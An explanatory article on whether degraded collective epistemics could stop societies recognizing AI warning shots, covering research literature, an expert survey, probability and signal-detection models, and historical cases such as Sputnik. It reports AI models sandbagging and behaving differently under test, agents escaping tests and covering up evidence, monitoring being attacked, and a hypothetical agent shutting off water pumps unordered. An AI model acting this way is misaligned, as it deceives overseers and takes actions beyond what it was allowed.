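# Degraded collective epistemics and the recognition of AI warning signs

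## AI warning shots and the argument that societies may miss them

An AI warning shot is an incident in which an AI system does limited harm, giving societies evidence of a much greater harm and time to prevent it. Many people who expect serious danger from advanced AI also expect a warning shot to come first. They hope it would move governments that had done little to act, as other shocks have. A common comparison is Sputnik. By 1957 Americans had heard about Soviet nuclear weapons and missile tests without much alarm. In October of that year the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit. Hardly anyone doubted that the satellite was there, and the public took fright. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which poured federal money into schools and universities. The shock set off a race rather than a slowdown, so the comparison calls for caution.

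Those who hold this hope seldom say that it depends on people learning of the incident, believing that it happened, and agreeing well enough on what it means. Since about 2020, researchers who study catastrophic risks have questioned whether people would do so. They argue that AI may damage the means by which societies establish facts, so that people disbelieve a warning, misread it or respond too late.

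### The basic terms

A *warning shot* is a single event. Suppose an AI agent instructed to cut costs at a water company stops the pumps in one town for a weekend, and investigators find that nobody ordered the shutdown. Nobody dies, but everyone can imagine a larger version. A *warning sign* is any evidence of a growing AI danger, whether or not it is an event. Examples include a laboratory test in which a model hides its abilities from its evaluators and a slow rise in the number of decisions that officials hand over to AI.

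*Collective epistemics* means the processes and institutions by which a society finds out what is true and comes to share that knowledge. For example, when a heat wave kills several hundred people, doctors certify the deaths, a statistical office counts them, newspapers print the count and most readers accept it. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, use "epistemic processes" to mean much the same thing, but include the tools people use to evaluate claims and make decisions. Those tools matter because AI systems now do a good part of the filtering and evaluating.

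*Epistemic security* means protecting a society's ability to produce, pass on and act on reliable information. For example, an electoral commission adds to epistemic security if it can trace a forged recording of a candidate and get a correction to voters before the polls close.

A *risk factor* is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity could survive but which would give the countries fighting it strong reasons to build or use nuclear and biological weapons. People who worry about missed warnings mostly treat poor collective epistemics as a risk factor, because they fear the disasters a confused society fails to prevent more than the confusion itself.

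### How the argument developed

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how democracies respond to crises. It was published in October of the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a series of workshops, Seger and colleagues worked through invented but plausible emergencies and asked how technology could worsen both external threats to a society and its internal vulnerabilities. They argue that a democracy responds to a crisis by coordinating the actions of many people, who cannot coordinate without reliable information, so anything that damages the production, distribution or assessment of information also damages the response, whatever the crisis.

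Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied this reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They wrote shortly before the release of ChatGPT and focused mainly on the AI that chooses what people see on search engines and social media. Companies that depend on advertising tune these systems to hold attention. Content that angers people holds attention well, so the systems promote it. Users increasingly see what they already agree with, and groups become polarized. Polarized users spread false claims more readily, which helps propagandists and polarizes the groups further. Politicians who represent a polarized public become less willing to compromise, which makes laws against large dangers harder to pass.

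Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called the outcome a "mediating" risk factor, meaning that it does harm through other dangers. They expected it to matter most where ordinary people's behaviour affects how bad things get, and gave pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as examples. For AI that escapes human control, they worried instead that states or companies in an arms race would cut corners on safety. But their account of political gridlock applies to any danger that needs legislation, including AI.

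The early papers treated the damage as uncertain. Clarke and Whittlestone described both benefits and harms. AI had already helped researchers predict the spread of the Zika virus and COVID-19, and better reasoning tools might help people make progress on hard problems they would otherwise fail to solve. But if many groups used persuasion tools that adapt their message to each user, society could splinter into communities with little dialogue between them, and merely knowing that such tools exist could lower people's trust in every source, including honest ones. They imagined these harms occurring during a pandemic more virulent than the last, with groups spreading falsehoods for their own ends.

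Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), listed the familiar threats: influence operations by adversaries, the erosion of trust in expertise, and extreme polarization. But she based her case for concern on what she called a rising threshold, meaning an increase in the level of epistemic security that a society needs to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces. Her case did not require the present situation to be especially dire or these threats to grow much worse. A country could keep its newspapers, courts and universities as good as they are now and still lose the ability to cope, because the crises had become more demanding.

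This assumes that there will be something to recognize. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, only one of which has a single unmistakable moment. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening economies, political institutions and networks of trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

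Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and the loss of rights reinforce one another. The scenario includes "epistemic insecurity" alongside hacked household devices and engineered pathogens. People can no longer tell AI-made content from authentic documents, so the shared ways of checking a claim stop working. Forged messages that imitate friends and colleagues cause the same problem in private life.

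A society on the accumulative path gets many warning signs, but each looks small and local, so it may never get a warning shot that forces a decision. The loss of reliable information is also one of the harms that accumulate, so people would have to judge each new sign with somewhat less reliable information than they had for the last.

By 2026, some people who had once assumed that a warning shot would settle the matter had come to doubt it, for three reasons. The first was the information environment. Political groups follow different feeds, and each can reframe an event, dismiss it or never hear of it. The second was the pace of progress. Newspaper readers could tell that something had changed when AlphaGo played a move in 2016 that no human expert would have expected, and again when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Large gains now arrive every few months, and to anyone not following closely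 they blur into steady improvement. The third was the range of dangers. Some people fear extinction, while others fear unemployment, surveillance or the end of human creativity, and each group is watching for its own warning. Several different alarms might confuse the public more than unite it, whereas Americans had a single rival to fear when Sputnik launched in 1957.

Only one of these worries, the fragmented information environment, concerns degraded collective epistemics. Rapid progress and a wide range of dangers would make AI hard to assess even in a country with excellent newspapers and calm politics.

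*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026), whose thirty authors include Seger and Kasirzadeh, gathers the evidence on damage to collective epistemics. It names three mechanisms by which AI could cause a general decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (letting a machine do one's thinking), and feedback loops among people and AI systems. Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. They also think that AI could improve collective judgement as no earlier technology has, though not by default. They conclude that humanity's ability to handle dangers of every kind, including those from AI, may depend on how well its institutions hold up, and that it may have to act while those institutions still function.

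### How experts rank the loss of a shared reality

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of how seriously experts take this risk and other risks from AI. The survey covered 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may change their minds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

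The experts considered 24 risks, including the "loss of consensus reality". The survey defined this as highly personalized AI-generated misinformation that shuts people into filter bubbles, where they see only what fits their existing beliefs, and so weakens social cohesion and politics. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). They did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The severity figures below assume no new precautions. Separately, each expert could pick up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns.

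| Risk | Experts naming it a top concern | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | not in top five | |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | not in top five | |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 3.49 | 21.5% |

The loss of a shared reality tied for fourth place among the experts' concerns with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have drawn at most 12.5%. It ranked lower by severity. The other two places in the top five went to competition between AI developers (3.49) and false information (3.44). Even so, the experts gave every risk on the list at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with practical precautions in place.

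Three features of the survey limit what these figures can show about missed warnings. First, the survey split what this literature calls degraded collective epistemics across several categories: false information, disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality, and overreliance on AI. Overreliance ranked eighth among top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Second, the severity scale counted a global breakdown of truth and trust as a catastrophe in its own right, alongside mass death and economic collapse. An expert could therefore rate the loss of consensus reality as catastrophic without believing it would make any other disaster more likely. Third, the survey asked about each risk separately, whereas the claim about warnings is that one risk makes others worse.

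Some experts made that claim anyway in their written comments. One described the loss of consensus reality as "the dissolution of the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes." But another, writing about false information, thought the added harm was limited because most people already know little and believe a good deal of nonsense from television. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their respondents were specialists in AI risk, some self-nominated, and that such specialists tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

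### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. A society responds to an AI warning only if enough people, including those with the power to act, share a recognition of what it means.
2. People reach that shared recognition only where collective epistemics work.
3. AI degrades collective epistemics.
4. It does so faster than societies repair the damage.

Conclusion: an AI warning shot may therefore fail. The incident may be real, and serious, and still bring no adequate response in time.

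The evidence on premise 1 is mostly historical. The most useful cases are those in which governments acted on the advice of a few officials while the public was divided or unaware, or did nothing although most people accepted the facts. Climate change is an obvious candidate for the second kind. If interests rather than beliefs held up action there, better information alone would not have been enough.

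The best evidence for premise 2 comes from cases where the same danger reached societies with different media and different levels of trust, as COVID-19 did. How much people rely on institutions also depends on the kind of warning. People need no special institutions to believe in an explosion they can see, but they need good ones to believe a laboratory's report that a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, because almost nobody can check such a report alone.

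Premise 3 is a claim about cause and effect, and researchers can test parts of it by experiment. They can show people *synthetic media* (text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) and measure what they believe afterwards, or compare people who rely on AI for answers with people who do not. Repeated surveys can track whether political groups are moving apart, but cannot easily show that AI is the cause. The literature also contains many scenarios, which are weaker evidence. For example, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a loop that could arise if AI systems report the news and other AI systems take in those reports and spread them further, contaminating the sources on which people and machines both rely. Evidence that AI improves people's judgement is also relevant, since the premise concerns the net effect.

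Premise 4 compares two speeds, so testing it requires measuring over time how quickly fakes, divisions or dependence on AI spread and how quickly courts, journalists, schools and technical tools catch up. The premise is appealing largely because a convincing imitation of an official's voice is now cheap to make, while tracing and correcting one still takes staff and time. Seger's argument about a rising threshold leads to the same conclusion even if premises 3 and 4 are both false. That argument requires evidence about the crises and whether they are becoming harder to understand.

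Researchers can also check the conclusion directly by examining who believed the reports of the 2026 AI incidents and what they did about them.

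## The steps from an incident to a response

In the earlier example, an AI agent stops a town's water pumps for a weekend. Six things have to happen before that incident protects anyone from a larger one.

1. Someone detects what happened and discloses it outside the water company.
2. Officials and the public accept the report as authentic.
3. Investigators attribute the shutdown to AI, which means ruling out a hacker or a careless engineer and working out which system did it and whose it was.
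4. People read the shutdown as a sign of a greater danger, and not only as one town's bad weekend.
5. Those who would have to act together know that the others have accepted this reading too.
6. Governments or companies turn the agreement into a response that works, in time.

In practice, the steps can overlap or happen out of order. Engineers may know that the AI caused the incident long before the public hears anything, and a minister may start drafting rules while investigators are still at work. But a failure at any one of the six steps can be enough to keep the warning from leading to a response.

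### The arithmetic of a chain

Call the steps A1 to A6. The chance that a warning succeeds is

P(success) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × P(A3 | A1 and A2) × … × P(A6 | A1 to A5)

where the bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have. Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the warning gets through 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it gets through only 26% of the time, so a society can miss most warnings even if it handles each step fairly well. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about a 98% chance.

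The formula also gives a rough idea of which steps are most worth improving. With five steps at 95% and one at 30%, the chance of success is about 23%. Raising one of the 95% steps to 100% increases that chance to only about 24%, while raising the 30% step to 60% increases it to about 46%.

Multiplying separate estimates for the six steps gives the wrong overall chance of success when the steps share a cause. Low trust is one such cause, because people who distrust officials are less likely to accept the report, believe the investigators or go along with the remedy. Suppose a country is equally likely to be trusting or distrustful, and each step succeeds 98% of the time in a trusting country and 62% in a distrustful one. The average for any single step is 80%, and six steps at 80% give 26%. The true figure is about 47%, the average of 89% (six steps at 98%) and 6% (six steps at 62%). Multiplying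 the averages gives too low a figure because successes cluster. A country that has got through five steps is probably a trusting one, so its chance at the sixth is about 95%.

With a 6% chance of responding to each warning, the distrustful country has only a 16% chance of responding to at least one of three separate warnings. A second warning may also fail if the reason the first one failed is still there.

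Success at one step can also make success at another less likely, in which case multiplying separate estimates for each step overstates the chance of a response. An accident caused by a weak AI leaves plenty of time to respond but is easy to dismiss as a weak AI's mistake, while one caused by a strong AI is more alarming but leaves less time. Few events might be both early enough and alarming enough, even if many are one or the other.

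### Evidence that stays with the developer

Everyone downstream notices when a dam bursts, but much of the evidence about AI is stored on developers' own computers, and the developers largely decide who sees it.

The clearest recent example is a warning sign rather than an incident. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The speed-up matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than outsiders can check them. Anthropic let the team see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talk to researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,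 though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it used that right. Scripps News reported the headline figure the same day in an Associated Press account, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but readers who doubted the figure had little to check it against. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

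Anthropic's reason is awkward because it may be valid. Evidence that research is accelerating also partly shows how to accelerate it, so a more convincing warning is also more useful to a competitor.

The public had also received a vaguer picture than the evaluators a few months earlier. Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The evaluators calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe,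 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders first heard in November that the threshold might have been crossed by July.

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of a small sample of staff. Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

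Developers also cannot disclose what they have failed to detect, and detection is getting harder. A model may behave well when its input looks like a test and differently afterwards, which makes a good test result weaker evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems. Investigators also need those properties to work out what happened in an incident, so losing them would make attribution harder too.

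Once a model is in use, developers commonly have another AI monitor its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In October 2026 METR announced that two testers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. The same month, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI systems' actions as critical security infrastructure, as these systems start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. That summer, AI agents had broken out of tests and reached real systems, and laboratories had responded by locking the agents down. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, objects that containment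 is impossible without visibility.

### Authenticity, attribution and meaning

After an incident is disclosed, people have to believe the report. A culprit can easily deny a true report because everyone knows that fakes exist. Political groups also trust different sources. Even if they all accept that something happened, they still have to agree on what caused it.

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), the LessWrong writer lc argued that the public would turn on AI companies after a disaster that the media could pin squarely on one of them. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, thought the difficulty would be assigning blame that clearly. He imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Experts variously blame an AI that hacked the controls, human hackers, terrorists or an accident, while the official account is that an asteroid hit a truck full of nuclear waste.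 A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but nobody knows which one, some experts still disagree, the public is unsure and the disaster is no longer news.

Even when people know what caused an incident, they can disagree about what it means. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, alarmed its users in 2023, the essayist Gwern Branwen said that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", a remark quoted in the comments on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. One person may see an incident as a warning while another sees it as a minor, already patched bug and can point out that nothing terrible happened.

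*The Lemoine Effect* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) describes how this can become a habit. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. By the time the technology justifies the alarm, people are used to dismissing it. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* (2024) was more hopeful, arguing that people would still be convinced if a model were caught subverting security measures in a way that only an escape attempt could explain, since that would demonstrate both impressive abilities and bad intentions.

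People can ignore a real danger (a missed warning) or react to one that is not there (a false alarm). Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, relates these two errors mathematically.

Suppose the evidence from each reported incident has a certain strength. This strength follows a bell curve centered on zero for harmless incidents, and one with the same spread but a higher average for incidents that reveal a real danger. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the evidence separates the two kinds of incident. Society responds whenever the evidence exceeds some cutoff, called the *criterion*. If the criterion lies midway between the averages, society responds to a share Φ(d′/2) of the real dangers and Φ(−d′/2) of the harmless incidents, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that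 lies below x.

| Discrimination | Criterion | Real dangers caught | Harmless incidents that cause alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | Midway | 84% | 16% |
| d′ = 1 | Midway | 69% | 31% |
| d′ = 1 | Low enough to keep catching 84% | 84% | 50% |
| d′ = 1 | High enough to keep false alarms at 16% | 50% | 16% |

A society that becomes more nervous or more sceptical only moves its criterion, which reduces either false alarms or missed dangers but increases the other. Poorer discrimination, meaning a lower d′, increases both. The worry about collective epistemics is about d′, so a wave of panics over harmless incidents does not refute it, because we should expect a society that is losing the ability to tell real dangers from imaginary ones to panic more often and miss more real dangers.

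The best place for the criterion depends on how rare real dangers are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one incident in twenty reveals a real danger, and a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. With d′ at 2, the policy that minimizes expected harm catches about 97% of the dangers and reacts to 43% of the harmless incidents. With d′ at 1, the best policy reacts to 88% of the harmless incidents, which is close to treating every incident as an emergency regardless of the evidence. No government would keep that up for long, because voters would tire of it. Officials would then raise the criterion and miss more of the real dangers.

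### Waiting for one another

Signal detection treats a society as one observer with one criterion, but real societies have many observers who watch one another, and some of them will act only if others do.

Suppose the heads of two rival AI companies have each privately concluded from the water incident that they should pause work on their next model. Each company gains if both pause, but loses four times as much if it pauses alone. To expect a gain from pausing, each head must be more than 80% sure that the other will pause too. Each knows that the other is making the same calculation, so both may carry on even though both are convinced of the danger.

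They lack *common knowledge*, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. Private briefings would not give them this, but a hearing with both of them in the room might, because each would see the other listening. A newspaper front page that the whole country read used to do something similar on a larger scale. When people get their news from separate feeds, they may all learn of an incident and believe it, but none can assume that the others did. Common knowledge of the danger removes one reason for each head to doubt that the other will pause, but it does not guarantee a pause, since each might still doubt the other's resolve.

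In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can greatly change how a crowd behaves. He imagined a hundred people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the third, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person and the riot would end there. The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would describe one as a violent mob and the other as peaceful citizens with a single troublemaker among them.

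Governments can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the first of ten governments will restrict dangerous AI training on its own, the second will do so once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up acting. If an election makes the second government slightly more cautious, so that it waits for two others, only the first acts, and the world appears unconcerned. Inaction is therefore poor evidence that nobody was worried. Similarly, the success of one warning does not mean that a similar warning will succeed again.

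Competing companies may be in a worse position than this, since each may refuse to act until all the others have, in which case none will. The model also depends on everyone being able to see who has acted, so a laboratory that quietly postpones an AI model does not prompt others to act.

A joint commitment can succeed even where a missing link would stop participants from joining one by one. In Granovetter's altered crowd, if all hundred had started together, each would have seen ninety-nine others rioting and had no reason to stop. The same applies to ten governments that sign on the same day. To arrange this, however, they must first find out that each would sign if the rest did, so they still need common knowledge.

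### Which events could bring restraint

Some advocates of an international halt to the development of more capable general AI judge possible warning shots by eight criteria. Their standard is demanding because they are looking for events that would lead to restraint on AI, not just any response. They have analyzed the case of a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-caused pandemic |
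|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible: AI already widens the circle of people able to develop dangerous pathogens |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful: it could overwhelm governments while hardly slowing AI development |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Strong |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a moment | Strong |
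| Unexpected | It falls outside what people had thought plausible | Strong |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Weak |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Weak |
| Response available | A policy is ready, with well-placed advocates | Not assessed: depends on preparation more than on the event |

Many people think first of a pandemic, which would have a large impact but would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 influenza began. Finding that AI helped design a virus would be even harder, because the virus might carry no trace of it. The best hope would be the AI company's records of what users asked. But the company may not have kept them, particularly if its filters failed to flag the conversation as dangerous, and it may prefer to hide the misuse. A careful attacker would spread the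 work over several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

Even a proven link between AI and a pandemic might not produce a backlash. Researchers would be using AI to design vaccines and track the outbreak, and AI companies could present the pandemic as a reason to build better AI for defence. Governments could reasonably conclude that they should prepare for pandemics and leave AI development alone.

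Some cyberattacks on vital services get much more attention than others. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down, motorists queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Disruption to daily life seems to make more of an impression than technical sophistication. But cyberattacks have been getting steadily worse for years, so people may see the first serious one by an AI as a continuation of that trend.

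None of the eight criteria separately addresses whether people will believe that the event happened, or know that others believe it. The criteria also require only that people perceive AI as the cause, so a disaster wrongly blamed on AI would pass. In signal detection terms, that would be a false alarm, even if people who want a halt might welcome it.

### Whether a clear warning would be enough

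Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that governments would respond well even to a clear danger. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) treats COVID-19 as a practice run. Early in 2021, Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to make governments sensible about biological risks. An obvious goal was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, the research often ran on public money, and only a handful of scientists had much interest in continuing it. By October 2022, he thought the campaign had achieved approximately nothing. AI is a harder problem because it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that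 if governments fail on the easier problem, nobody should count on them to handle AI well.

One objection he took fairly seriously was that the advisers who understood the danger were young and had little standing, but in twenty years might be senior enough for governments to listen to them. He replied that anyone who relies on this should explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

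The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, answered that a government can be bad at one thing and good at something harder. He said that COVID-19 is a single case and that he would still put the chance of sensible government action on AI at perhaps 10%. Other readers cited the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which was surely harder to achieve than a ban on one type of laboratory work. Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's summary of such cases, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. This is discouraging for AI because a great many people want it.

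Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, thought Soares was focusing on the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved, whatever governments did. A company that had seen the danger for itself could assign more people to safety without waiting for a law. They have a point, but a company that slows down alone faces the problem of the two rivals described above.

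lc had made the strongest case for optimism a few months before Soares wrote, using the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Nobody could show that the accident had killed a single person. Yet opponents of nuclear power then secured regulation so heavy that, in lc's view, new American plants no longer made economic sense. The difference from COVID-19 was that the public had an industry to blame. A reader called Bucky, in the comments on lc's post, pointed to other differences. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without anyone else's cooperation, whereas pandemics cross borders. Growth that never happens is less visible than money spent on preparedness. And the anti-nuclear movement was much bigger than any lobby for preventing pandemics. On the first of these counts, AI looks more like a pandemic than a reactor.

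Comparison with Three Mile Island also shows a weakness in treating COVID-19 as a practice run. Soares presents the pandemic as a warning that everyone saw and governments still failed to act on. But nobody has established that gain-of-function research caused it, so the warning about that research never got past the attribution step. His example cannot show how governments would treat a disaster whose cause they all accepted. Policy on the research was also still developing after 2022, when a reader asked Soares whether restrictions within the year would change his mind. By August 2025, *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) reported that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but that there was little or no visible coordination between countries.

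Two of the replies to Soares give numerical estimates, but these do little to settle the question. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens, 50% that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, 35% that they have the influence to carry it out and 5% that the plan then makes the difference between doom and a good future. Multiplied together, these give 0.66%. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. Given one, he thought it 80% likely that society would shift resources towards safety, and 70% likely that this would suffice. If a warning shot does happen, Lifland's figures imply a chance of success just under 1%, and Larsen's imply 56%. They were answering slightly different questions, since Lifland counted only cases in which the warning itself changed the outcome. Both called their figures rough.

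Yudkowsky and Soares later added a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on how competent governments are. They argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will probably come from a much weaker system, and people will draw lessons about weak systems. They also compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes, down to the wiring, and change the design because they understood the spacecraft. AI developers respond to misbehaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

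They still see some hope. They point out that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw their chance. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had a plan ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* complains that almost no one is working on what to do when a warning shot comes.

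### When a recognized warning speeds up a race

Sputnik passed the early steps about as well as any warning could. The Soviet government announced the launch, so everyone knew whose satellite it was, and amateurs around the world could pick up its signal on their own radios. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the US Navy's chief of research, dismissed it as a hunk of iron that almost anyone could launch, but he failed to calm the public. Americans saw the launch as a sign of a worse threat, since a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities.

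The response to Sputnik was quick and generous. After the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a national science foundation with a first-year budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave the foundation only $3.5 million in its first full year. By 1959 the foundation's budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik. Federal spending on education grew almost sixfold between 1953 and 1960. This response counts as a success on the six steps. But Americans had taken the satellite to mean that they were behind, and that belief leads a country to speed up.

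An AI incident could have the same effect. A government that watched an AI shut down a rival's water supply might conclude that it needed such a system first. Military demonstrations seem especially likely to have this effect. If software written by AI let one drone defeat ten ordinary ones, generals in other countries would be alarmed and would ask for the same software. Rob Bensinger, replying to lc, thought it entirely plausible for a warning shot to delay dangerous AI or to bring it closer.

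Americans in 1957 also misjudged the danger. Fear of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour grew after Sputnik, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles ready to launch, fewer than the United States was on course to have. By then the American build-up was well under way.

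## Synthetic media and doubt about real evidence

Anyone with a suitable radio could check that Sputnik was in orbit. Few AI incidents will be that easy to check, and AI can now produce convincing text, images, audio and video at almost no cost. This could interfere with a warning in two ways. False reports could spread in the hours before anyone knows the facts, so that people hear of an incident that never happened or misunderstand one that did. People could also dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

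### Rumours in the first hours

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old born in Cardiff murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were falsely blaming a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law stopped them from identifying a suspect under 18 or publishing details that might prejudice his trial. Riots broke out across the country, and many of the rioters targeted mosques and migrants.

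According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British members of parliament, false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million views on X in twelve days. X listed a false name for the attacker among its British trends, and TikTok suggested the name to people searching for something else. TikTok stopped suggesting it that evening but did not remove it from search results until the next day. X relies on notes written by users to correct false posts. A campaign group checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts and found such notes on about one of them (0.1%).

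The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that the lack of official information had left a vacuum in which misinformation could grow. A later case seems to support this. In May 2025 a driver drove into crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade, and officials quickly disclosed his race and ethnicity. Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* credits the disclosure with helping to prevent further false stories, but warns that it may not work next time. The police were also freer to speak because the driver was an adult.

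AI played only a small part in Southport, where the rumour that did the damage was a made-up name in plain text. MPs heard that AI-made images had added to the hostility, and that a website which spread the name had probably used generative AI to assemble its stories. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, from the police inspectorate HMICFRS, described the causes of the riots as complex and said that the speed and volume of online content had further fuelled their spread. Southport is therefore weak evidence that synthetic media is dangerous, though it is good evidence of the danger of slow official information.

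Inventing a whole incident is harder. Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes* (2019) describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency once tried to convince Americans of a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story spread far, because the hoaxers had no evidence and the facts were easy to check. Chesney and Citron worried that the next hoax might include a faked recording of the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calling for a cover-up.

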